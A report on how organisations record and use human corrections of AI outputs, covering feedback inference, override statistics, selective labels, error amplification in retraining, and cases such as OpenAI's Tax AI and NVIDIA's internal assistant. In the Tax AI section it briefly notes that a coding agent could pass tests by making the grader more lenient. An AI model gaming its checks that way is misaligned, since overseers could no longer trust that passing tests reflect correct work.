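A recorded setting can also help researchers find the cause of a behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. The company compared responses by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The researchers therefore examined how that personality was trained, and found a score that tended to favour answers mentioning such creatures.

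### Asking for a reason

The reason is the only field that requires extra work from the reviewer. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users could rate an answer, choose a reason from a menu and write a comment. They rated 47 of 815 answers. Of those ratings, 26 had a reason from the menu and 18 had a comment, usually on a negative rating. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot, although more than a thousand people went on to use the assistant.

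Choosing a label from a menu is quick and makes answers easy to count, but the label may not be specific enough to act on. Six of the negative ratings in Brussels had the label "omission". One of those users added that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not to pathology. The hospital's software had indexed the pathology results incorrectly, which an engineer can fix. Another user gave a positive rating but commented that the assistant had got a surgical procedure wrong, so a count of the ratings alone would have recorded that answer as a success.

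Menus also leave out reasons their designers did not foresee. One doctor who overrode the blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* wrote "Does not have CKD", referring to the kidney disease that had set off the alert. Either the alert or the doctor was wrong about the diagnosis, and none of the specific menu options would have shown that they disagreed.

Free text picks up such surprises, but few people write it and somebody has to read it. Requiring a reason does not always solve this, as the meaningless entries in Riyadh showed. Doctors had to accept the blood-pressure alert, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it before they could continue. One of them responded "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this kind of alert). Postponing the alert required no reason, and doctors did so 182 times, with some postponing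 it at visit after visit. They may have been short of time, or they may have postponed it to avoid giving a reason.

Software can also try to infer a reason from the reviewer's behaviour, without extra work for the reviewer. Comparing the draft with the reply that went out shows that the employee removed the refund and added the warranty, but not why. Griot and colleagues suggest logging how long users take to ask their next question. That signal is harder to interpret, because both satisfied and annoyed doctors may ask a second question quickly.

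They also argue that every extra click or text box lowers the response rate. This is plausible, but the pilot did not compare interfaces. A sensible arrangement for the shop would be to save both versions automatically, show a short menu with an optional comment box, and ask follow-up questions about only a sample of cases. The employee could answer those after dealing with the customer, but might have forgotten the details by then.

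### Corrections that nobody filed

In a conversation, the user's next message often contains the reason they would otherwise have entered in a form. If the employee had typed "No, she's past the 30 days" to the assistant instead of rewriting the draft, software could have built most of the record from that message and the draft before it.

A language model can find such messages, as one did in the logs of Google's developers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a model label every user turn after the first, using a scheme with four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. They also labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns.

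Many of these messages concern only the person who wrote them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model judged that 47.9% would. The rest might still help the system adapt to the person who gave it.

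They then tested whether the accepted feedback was useful by having two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without it. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. Another model scored the results, and its scores on real conversations agreed poorly with those of human checkers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.24. On artificial errors, where the right answer was known, kappa was 0.81 and feedback again helped both models, so it is more certain that feedback helps than how much it helps.

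### OpenAI's feedback system

OpenAI combines such inferred feedback with the feedback users give deliberately. Stuart Sy, who works there, described the system in a 2026 talk at a conference held by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems. Arize published an account of the talk, and ZenML also summarized it in *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026).

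OpenAI used to keep feedback in spreadsheets and in separate systems that individual teams had built. Each channel also over-represented some users, because ratings come from people willing to click and feedback from sales calls comes from important customers. The company moved everything into one store and recorded each item's source. Without that record, staff could mistake a burst of complaints on Reddit for the opinion of all users.

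A language model then looks for corrections, but only in the conversations of users who have agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. According to Sy, this increased the volume of usable feedback two- to threefold. As ZenML points out, the talk did not properly address how reliable the inferred feedback is, and people who agree to training may differ from those who don't.

The system sorts feedback in two ways. It places known failures in a taxonomy, a tree of categories that all teams share. A complaint about goblins might go under response quality, then relevance, then style. Teams can then track how common each category is across releases.

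A taxonomy has no category for a failure that nobody has noticed, so the system also looks for clusters of similar items. It converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then searches a recent period, such as the past week, for items whose nearest neighbours are unusually close, and a language model helps judge whether they form a real group. If people confirm a new cluster, it can become a permanent category.

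According to OpenAI, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led to a check, and a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. ZenML calls clustering essential to discovering the goblins, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention clustering.

A better example of the system's value is a case in which ChatGPT's voice mode displayed an image incorrectly. Someone forwarded a screenshot without steps for reproducing the fault or any idea of how many users had it. Codex searched the store for similar complaints and used details stored with those conversations to find the right logs. It then traced the fault to the code and submitted a report and a proposed fix. The company chose to present this single success, and neither account gives the share of such fixes that engineers accept.

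### Measuring the errors in inferred feedback

Software that infers feedback from conversations may flag a message that is not feedback or miss one that is. Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. About four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback (61.1% precision), and it missed nearly two thirds of the real feedback (35.9% recall). Current models are much stronger, but even people sometimes disagree about what counts as feedback. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 for whether a message was feedback at all and 0.60 for its exact type.

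Measured accuracy also depends on the test material. The same model and prompt were right 81.1% of the time on short excerpts that all ended in feedback, but 41.6% of the time on whole conversations. A company that checks its labels therefore has to sample from ordinary traffic.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their filter by having a person review 165 of its verdicts. The reviewer found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the other 6.7%. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Of the verdicts the reviewer could judge, 92% were right.

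Checking only the flagged messages would not reveal how many the software had missed. Suppose that it reads 10,000 messages at the shop and flags 1,000. An employee checks 200 of the flagged ones and finds 160 correct, a precision of 80%, which suggests about 800 real pieces of feedback among the 1,000. The employee also checks 200 of the 9,000 unflagged messages and finds six that the software should have flagged. That is 3%, or about 270 in all, and so

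recall = 800 / (800 + 270) ≈ 75%

This estimate rests on only six missed messages. Allowing only for chance in that number, the true recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 89%. A shop that wants a more precise estimate should spend most of its checking time on the unflagged messages.

The team has to repeat the checks whenever the labelling model or its instructions change, since a new version may flag more complaints even if users are no less satisfied. Arize therefore recommends storing the user's original words, the labelling software's version and its confidence with each inferred item. The team can then relabel old messages with the new version before comparing months.

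## What an override shows about the system, and what it does not

Even a complete record of an override doesn't establish whether the reviewer was right. If the employee in the refund case misread the purchase date, the deleted draft was correct and the reply that went out was wrong. An override is therefore only evidence of an error, and its strength depends on how often the system errs and how well the reviewer can recognize errors.

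### How many overrides hit real errors

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong output, and f the chance that a reviewer overrides a correct one. Then

override rate = ed + f(1 − e)

The term ed covers overrides of real errors, and f(1 − e) covers overrides of correct outputs, so

share of overrides that hit real errors = ed / [ed + f(1 − e)]

Suppose that the shop's assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 5% of them are wrong. The employees catch 60% of the wrong drafts and override 2% of the correct ones. They stop 30 of the 50 wrong drafts, let 20 through, and replace 19 of the 950 correct ones. The shop counts 49 overrides, a rate of 4.9%, but only 30 of those (61%) were of wrong drafts. Of the 951 drafts that employees accepted, 20 (2.1%) are wrong. Mistaken overrides make up a large share of the total, even though employees override only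 2% of correct drafts, because there are 19 times as many correct drafts as wrong ones.

The shop sees only the 49 overrides. It doesn't know e, d or f, and very different values can produce the same rate:

| Drafts that are wrong (e) | Wrong drafts caught (d) | Correct drafts overridden (f) | Override rate | Overrides that hit real errors | Accepted drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
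| 5% | 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 82% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 50% | 4% | 4.9% | 20% | 1.1% |

Careless reviewing also makes a system look better. If the employees in the top row caught only a third of the wrong drafts, the override rate would fall to 3.6%, while the share of accepted drafts with errors would rise to 3.5%. This matters most when a company compares override rates over time.

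### Do people override the right outputs?

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the recorded reasons for the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

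Assessors within a study agreed closely (kappas ran from 0.79 to 0.97), so the spread in approval rates probably reflects differences in the alerts, the doctors or the criteria. In one study, assessors approved 92% of overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% of overrides of drug interaction warnings. In three studies in intensive care units, they approved 0%, 82% and 84% of overrides of interaction warnings. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figure to decide how far to trust its own overrides. These percentages cover only the alerts that doctors rejected, so they don't show how often doctors followed a bad one.

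A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a fuller test. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls warrant investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical model has scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children to help them decide. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls.

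A high enough score made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to drop the call. Workers sent 66% of these flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged only because the score was wrong. In the formula's terms, they caught 43% of the wrong flags and overrode somewhat less than 34% of the right ones, a real but modest difference. Overriding a correct score was not necessarily a mistake, because the score covers only one of the things a worker has to consider.

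The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had noticed a real difference between the two groups.

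De-Arteaga and colleagues give likely reasons for this success. The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, so they had the correct information even when the model did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse, but the study could not test that.

Sales forecasts allow a stricter check. Actual sales are recorded whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so a company can compare both the software's forecast and the human's with the same result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues made this comparison for four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). The data, described in their earlier working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), consist of 66,068 forecasts for individual products at three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff at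 the manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts, while the retailer's staff adjusted 8% to 14% of the weekly ones.

Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. Upward adjustments were also larger. At the manufacturers, they raised the forecast by 57.5% on average, while downward adjustments lowered it by 21.7%. A developer who has data on the direction of overrides and their effect on accuracy, rather than only a count, could give less weight to upward corrections than to downward ones.

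As with many of the hospital alerts, an override of a forecast can be right without revealing a fault in the model. The companies' software projected past sales forward, while the staff who met to adjust its numbers knew about promotions, weather forecasts and customers' plans. If they raised a forecast because of a coming promotion, they were using information the software didn't have. Retraining on the corrected number would not help unless the developers also gave the software the promotion calendar.

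### Accepting out of habit

A reviewer may accept an output after hardly reading it, so acceptance is not reliable evidence of confidence in the output. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), reports that 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

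The experiment was small, and doctors may behave differently when a real patient is waiting. But the catch rate of one third is the same as in the careless case above. A company that treated every accepted draft as an example of a good reply would be training on the errors its reviewers missed.

Training people to be critical does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half were given advice with errors planted in three of the cases. This half averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

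Newer models make fewer such errors, but the trial measured how people respond when an error occurs. Fewer errors could even make reviewers less watchful, though the trial did not examine this.

Help at the moment of decision can work. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

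*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who answered questions after talking to a language model. Its results are a little more encouraging about unaided judgement, because participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But the study found no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

An unused output can be just as hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The software had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Counting each unused draft as a rejection would have recorded thousands of rejections for drafts that nobody needed.

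### Cases that never get a label

A label is the answer that a developer treats as correct when training or testing a system. Reviewers can label only the cases they see. *Human-in-the-loop validation*, from the automation company UiPath, describes software that sorts incoming messages and sends one to a person only when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the software sorts a message wrongly but its confidence is above the threshold, nobody checks the message. An archive of overrides from such a system therefore contains many errors, all made with low confidence.

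A human decision can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right, which researchers call the **selective labels problem**. D'Amour (2025) describes an example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, from his work advising a company that made small loans. Loan officers approved or refused each application, and the company recorded repayments. When a model recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but he couldn't check the model's recommendations to approve loans that officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

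When a bank employee overrides a live model's approval of a loan application, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose employees refuse 300 of 1,000 applications, including 60 that the model would have approved. Anywhere from none to all of those 60 applicants might have repaid, so the number of defaults under the model's decisions is uncertain by 60, however carefully the bank studies the loans it did make.

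*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail cases as an example. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses probabilities to describe the consequence for training. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of an outcome Y for a case with features X. But a model trained on the recorded outcomes learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a person chose to act on the case. For a child-welfare hotline, that is the risk to children in cases that a call worker thought worth investigating. The model could be accurate for these children and wrong about children in the cases that workers dismissed.

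### When the output shapes its own label

Reviewers usually see the system's answer before they give their own, and it influences them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

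If a hospital used these ratings as training labels, about 80% of the inexperienced readers' labels for the 12 images would be wrong, and the next version of the system would be trained on them. Real products may err on fewer than 12 of every 40 images, but the images they get wrong are the ones for which the hospital needs an independent answer.

A wrong prediction can change what happens to the patient as well as what the reviewer writes down. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which patients in intensive care will die. Suppose it predicts death for someone who would have survived. Doctors trust the prediction and switch from treatment to palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the mistake looks like a correct prediction. When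 developers retrain the model on recent records, it becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients.

A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), calls this process **error amplification** and defines it by how the recorded label is set. Let y be the outcome without the model's influence, with 1 for death. The recorded label is 1 if y = 1. It is also 1 if y = 0, the model predicts 1, and the error carries through to the patient, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the label is 0.

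The records can go wrong quickly. In the data that Adam and colleagues used, about 10% of patients died, or roughly 100 in every 1,000. A model with a false positive rate of 20% would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If every error carries through (p = 1), the hospital records 280 deaths, and the model caused 180 of them.

Adam and colleagues ran the tests on past records, so they did not affect any patient's care. They took records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, changed the labels according to this rule, and retrained models as the years went by. Yearly updates helped a great deal when there was no feedback. When the feedback was included, a model trained only on the first two years did better than one updated every year.

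The usual measure of quality, the area under the curve, could fail to show the damage. In one test it stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the updates had raised the predicted risk for patients in general but left their order about the same. Retraining on only the latest year's data was among the worst options, because it excluded the older, uncorrupted records that would have helped offset the corrupted ones.

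Human scepticism slowed the deterioration in these simulations. In the 2022 paper, a model with a 20% false positive rate deteriorated less when people corrected a random half of its errors than a model that started with a 10% rate and received no corrections. Raising the threshold for predicting death removes only borderline errors, while people can also catch high-confidence ones. So overrides protect future training data as long as reviewers use their own judgement.

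Full automation with every error carrying through is a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers in Toronto studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The risk there comes from correct warnings, because when one leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the records make it look like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) had already analysed this kind of problem in theory.

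In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts through surveys and charts and used the results to simulate retraining. They estimate that retraining once on the affected records would reduce the area under the curve by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up over repeated rounds. This hospital could tolerate the loss from one round, but the effect is large enough to monitor.

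### Ways of checking, and what they cost

Random audits supply the missing numbers in the formula. If the shop carefully rechecks all 1,000 drafts in the opening example, including the accepted ones, it learns that 30 of the 49 overrides were right and 20 accepted drafts were wrong, and it can then calculate e, d and f. Checking every draft is rarely practical, so the shop would check a random sample.

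If some drafts have a higher chance of review than others, the shop has to **weight each case by its probability of review**. Suppose that the assistant writes 10,000 drafts in a month and the software flags 1,000 as uncertain. Employees check all of those and find 200 errors. They also check a random 450 of the other 9,000, or one in twenty, and find nine errors. Each of the nine stands for 20 drafts, so the estimated total is

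200 + (9 × 20) = 380 errors, or 3.8% of all drafts

Without the weights, 209 errors in 1,450 checked drafts would suggest an error rate of 14.4%. The audit finds one error for every 50 checks, compared with one for every five among the flagged drafts. Like the earlier estimate of missed feedback, the total is imprecise, and chance alone could put it anywhere between about 280 and 540.

Weighting works here because the shop chose the 450 drafts at random. For records from ordinary work, weighting needs two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out. The first is that, among cases that look the same in the records, the chance of getting a label does not depend on the true answer. This fails if a judge or loan officer reacts to something nobody wrote down, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. The second is that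 every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. This fails if confident outputs never go to a reviewer, because weighting cannot make up for a group with no labels.

**Second reviewers** are most useful if they answer without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. This doubles the work on each case, and disagreements need a third person. Reviewers who agree can still both be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that uses experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent and uses observed outcomes elsewhere. The method performed best in every simulation except where the experts shared a bias, which is its known failure mode.

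Adam and colleagues suggest a less demanding variant, in which clinicians give their opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. The difference shows how far the model swayed them, and developers can leave cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update. Because asking twice interrupts clinicians' work, Adam and colleagues propose doing it only for a random fraction of patients.

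Outcome data can show whether the reviewer or the system was right, but it arrives late and doesn't exist for anything the reviewer prevented. Experts can estimate some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predictions about neurological recovery, does this for patients whose outcomes can't be known because of how they were treated. It scores the model separately on those patients to keep the experts' estimates apart from observed outcomes.

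A randomised trial avoids some of the guesswork. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a person decides every case but sees the AI's advice only in randomly chosen ones. The comparison shows whether the advice improves decisions, even though the outcomes of refused applications remain unknown. It can only give a range for how well the AI would do on its own. The drawback is that some staff work without the tool during the trial.

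Developers can also **discard suspect cases** before retraining. In the intensive care simulations, dropping every new case in which the model had predicted death worked best. But this throws away many correct labels, and it improved results on this data even without feedback, so it may work less well elsewhere. Attempts to pick out individual corrupted labels did poorly. On a set of credit data, none of the methods beat chance.

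### Keeping live corrections out of training

These problems are the reason to wait before using a correction in training. UiPath builds this wait into its product. When a person corrects a message's category, the software immediately uses the correction to process that message and marks the case as an exception, but the model doesn't change. Later, a model trainer reviews the exception and relabels the message, and only that label can go into training. UiPath's reason is that labels from live work may be incomplete or biased.

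In the opening example, training on 19 of the 49 overrides would teach the assistant to abandon a correct answer. The employee also has a different aim from the trainer. An employee who wants a message to reach the right department may fix only the category that affects routing and ignore two others, which is good enough for the customer but makes the override a poor training example.

The objection to a second check is that somebody has to label each case again. A queue of exceptions can also go unread, as the alert comments did at Partners HealthCare. Automatic filters can do some of the checking before fine-tuning, but they make errors too. UiPath publishes no figures on how many corrections its trainers change, so a company would have to measure that on its own sample. If trainers confirm nearly all the corrections, the second check is probably not worth the extra work.

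The delay does less harm if the company separates investigating a fault from training on it. Three similar overrides in a morning are a good reason for an engineer to look at the refund policy that day, even if one turns out to be the employee's mistake. An unneeded investigation wastes an hour, but a wrong training label can affect every later customer with the same question and is much harder to trace.

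## Turning repeated corrections into tests and fixes

An engineer who looks into several wrong refund drafts may find the fault in the documents, software or instructions the model depends on, rather than in the model itself. A fault in any of these can produce the same bad draft, and retraining the model would leave it in place.

### Why the remedy is often not retraining

Anthropic resolved the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code without retraining the model, although they had sounded like a problem with the model. It restored a default setting, fixed a bug and removed an instruction from the prompt.

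Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, looked for faults in SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team runs. They proposed three fixes, none of which involves training. Requests of five characters or fewer failed 7.3% of the time, so the agent should ask what the user wants before it starts a long report. The agent had used its template for summarising files 93 times when nobody had uploaded a file, so the conditions for using that template should be stricter. Normal answers that arrived within five seconds failed 38.7% of the time, so the software should try again when an answer is empty or incomplete.

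Ren and Ahn tie each fix to the metric it should improve, so the team can later tell whether the fix worked. According to AWS's guide for agent builders, *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, this check is the step teams most often skip. The SharpInsight fixes were not yet in use, so they have no results.

It is hard to say how often the model itself is at fault. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) traced failures in software that agents had built and attributed only 5.6% of them directly to a lack of ability in the model. Those failures could block another 21% of the requirements, which depended on the missing parts. The 5.6% also excludes overlooked requirements and poor checking, which were counted separately, though a stronger model might make fewer of those mistakes too.

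*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,268 posts and code samples about faulty agents into eleven types of bug. Most types concern code, settings or outside services. One concerns the prompt, and another concerns the model, as when a developer asks a chat model for an image it cannot produce. People post online mainly about code they can't get to work, so the collection gives little evidence of how often each fault occurs in finished products and is more useful as a list of places to look for bugs.

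Retraining a model on its failures without diagnosing their causes can also make it worse. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) created artificial logs of failures by small language models, with increasing amounts of noise. Simply retraining on the failures lowered performance by up to 43 points. Their system sorts failures by cause before training and checks for damage afterwards. It improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios. They also warn that a badly formatted prompt can look like a failure of the model.

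The table lists seven causes of a repeated correction, with an invented version of each for the shop.

| Cause | What happened at the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Nobody had added the returns policy to the assistant's library | Add it, and make someone responsible for keeping it current |
| Bad retrieval | The policy was in the library, but the search returned the one for another country | Repair the index, the search terms or the ranking of results |
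| Software fault | The order system supplied the delivery date, 12 days after the purchase, so day 41 looked like day 29 | Repair the code |
| Unclear prompt | The prompt asked for generous treatment of unhappy customers and did not mention the limit | Rewrite the instruction |
| Wrong policy | The assistant correctly refused refunds in the fifth week, and managers kept granting them | Change the policy, or tell managers to follow it |
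| Poor handover | A colleague had promised a refund by phone, but the note never reached the assistant | Change what staff and software pass on with a case |
| Model weakness | The assistant had the right policy, dates and instructions, and still miscounted the days | Let ordinary code count the days, use a stronger model, or fine-tune |

With a complete record, the engineer can check most of these causes from the trace. For the last row, it helps to give the model the correct policy and date with a plain instruction and run the case several times. If the model now answers correctly, the fault was in its earlier input. The engineer has to talk to people to check for a wrong policy or a poor handover, because the trace may show the assistant doing everything right.

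### Following one field through Tax AI

OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built software called Tax AI for Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Accountants upload a client's files, the software fills in a draft return, and the accountants review it.

The later version turns corrections into tests and fixes, whereas the early version stored them without their context. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with "fair rental days", the number of days an owner rented out a property at a fair price, which is a field on Schedule E, the US tax form for rental income. They don't say how often the software actually missed the field.

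The number of fair rental days may be anywhere in a client's handwritten notes, emails or spreadsheets. Tax AI sorts these files, extracts the values it needs, notes the source of each, and transfers them to the accountants' tax program. Suppose it leaves the fair rental days blank. The accountant finds the number, enters it and files the return.

Software then compares the stored proposal with the filed return and creates a row for each field, with both values and a note on whether any difference seems to need action. Many differences don't, because they reflect a preference, a figure from the previous year or a change at another stage of the work. But it is a real error if Tax AI overlooked the fair rental days when they were in the client's papers.

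The system groups similar rows, and people review a group when the same field keeps coming up, so a single miss does not yet become a task for Codex. If the reviewers agree the fault is real, it becomes a set of test cases, each with a client's source files and the expected answer.

Codex then investigates the cause. Tax AI may not support the field, may not recognise the way clients write it, may be reading the wrong document, or may find the number but fail to transfer it. Engineers review Codex's fix after it has gone through the tests for fair rental days and a broader set for rental income. When the evidence is ambiguous, the case goes back to the product team.

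Codex can read the trace, the client's documents and the filed return, but can't change them. It can change the program that grades the tests, which is sometimes necessary because the grader may count a harmless difference as an error. But an agent could also pass a test by making the grader more lenient, so engineers should review changes to the grader especially closely.

The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter to 86% in six weeks, and the shares with 90% and 100% right grew even faster. Over the season, the software also moved from simple wage and interest forms to harder ones, which should have made high scores more difficult to reach. For rental properties, precision and recall took about six weeks and a lot of engineers' time to reach 90%. Srinivasan and colleagues say much of this work could be reused for other complicated forms.

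Srinivasan and colleagues mention no control group, such as firms that kept the launch version all season, so other changes may explain part of the rise. Engineers were adding support for new forms at the same time, and accountants may have learned which files to upload. Srinivasan and colleagues also do not explain how the team selected the "scored returns" that the figures cover.

The measure has a weakness: it treats the filed return as correct, so the score would rise if accountants came to trust the software and overlooked more of its mistakes. The builders could have answered part of the question by running the launch version on the source files of later returns and comparing its results with the new version's. That would hold the clients and their papers constant, but it wouldn't separate the effect of corrections from that of other engineering work. Both builders also have a commercial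 interest in a good result, and OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings.

### Two components of NVIDIA's assistant

NVIDIA used feedback to replace individual models inside NVInfo, its internal assistant, which answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, holidays and company policy. A router, itself a language model, sends each question to one of several specialised parts. Another model rewrites the question into search terms.

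Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, collected 1,224 ratings in the three months after the release, 495 of them negative. They found 26 routing errors (5.25%) among the negative ratings. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the part that handles public holidays instead of the one for company policy. They also checked 250 of the negative cases for rewriting errors and found ten. In one, the software expanded RESS, which stands for Real Estate & Site Services, to "Resource Planning". They put the share of rewriting errors at 3.2%, although ten in 250 would be 4%.

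Both components had used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The team replaced both copies with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version.

| Component | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Question rewriting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The router became much faster but no more accurate. Training still mattered, because the small model was right only 14% of the time without any adjustment and 86% of the time with a better prompt.

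The gain in rewriting is less certain. The team had so few real examples that it used four of them to generate about 5,000 artificial ones, and kept a tenth of those for the test. The new model got 18 or 19 more answers right out of about 500, which could be chance. The test also can't show how well the model handles employees' real questions.

Even a perfect repair of both components would have left the other 453 negative ratings, 91.5% of the total, which had different causes or none that the team identified. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the steps that find documents, rank them and write the answer need more work. Diagnosis was the main obstacle, because employees' comments often didn't identify the cause and reading cases by hand was slow. A company with this problem may fix the faults it can recognise most easily, whether or not they are the most common.

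### Predicting what people will change

A warehouse experiment that predates language-model agents handled overrides differently. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it so as to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

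Sun and colleagues found that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for two reasons. Sometimes they knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution, and sometimes they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of an order with many items or unusual shapes, which may fit the box in theory but is difficult to pack.

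The researchers used past behaviour to predict which orders a worker would probably switch to a larger box. The new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start. To test it, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the same study, reports that it covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

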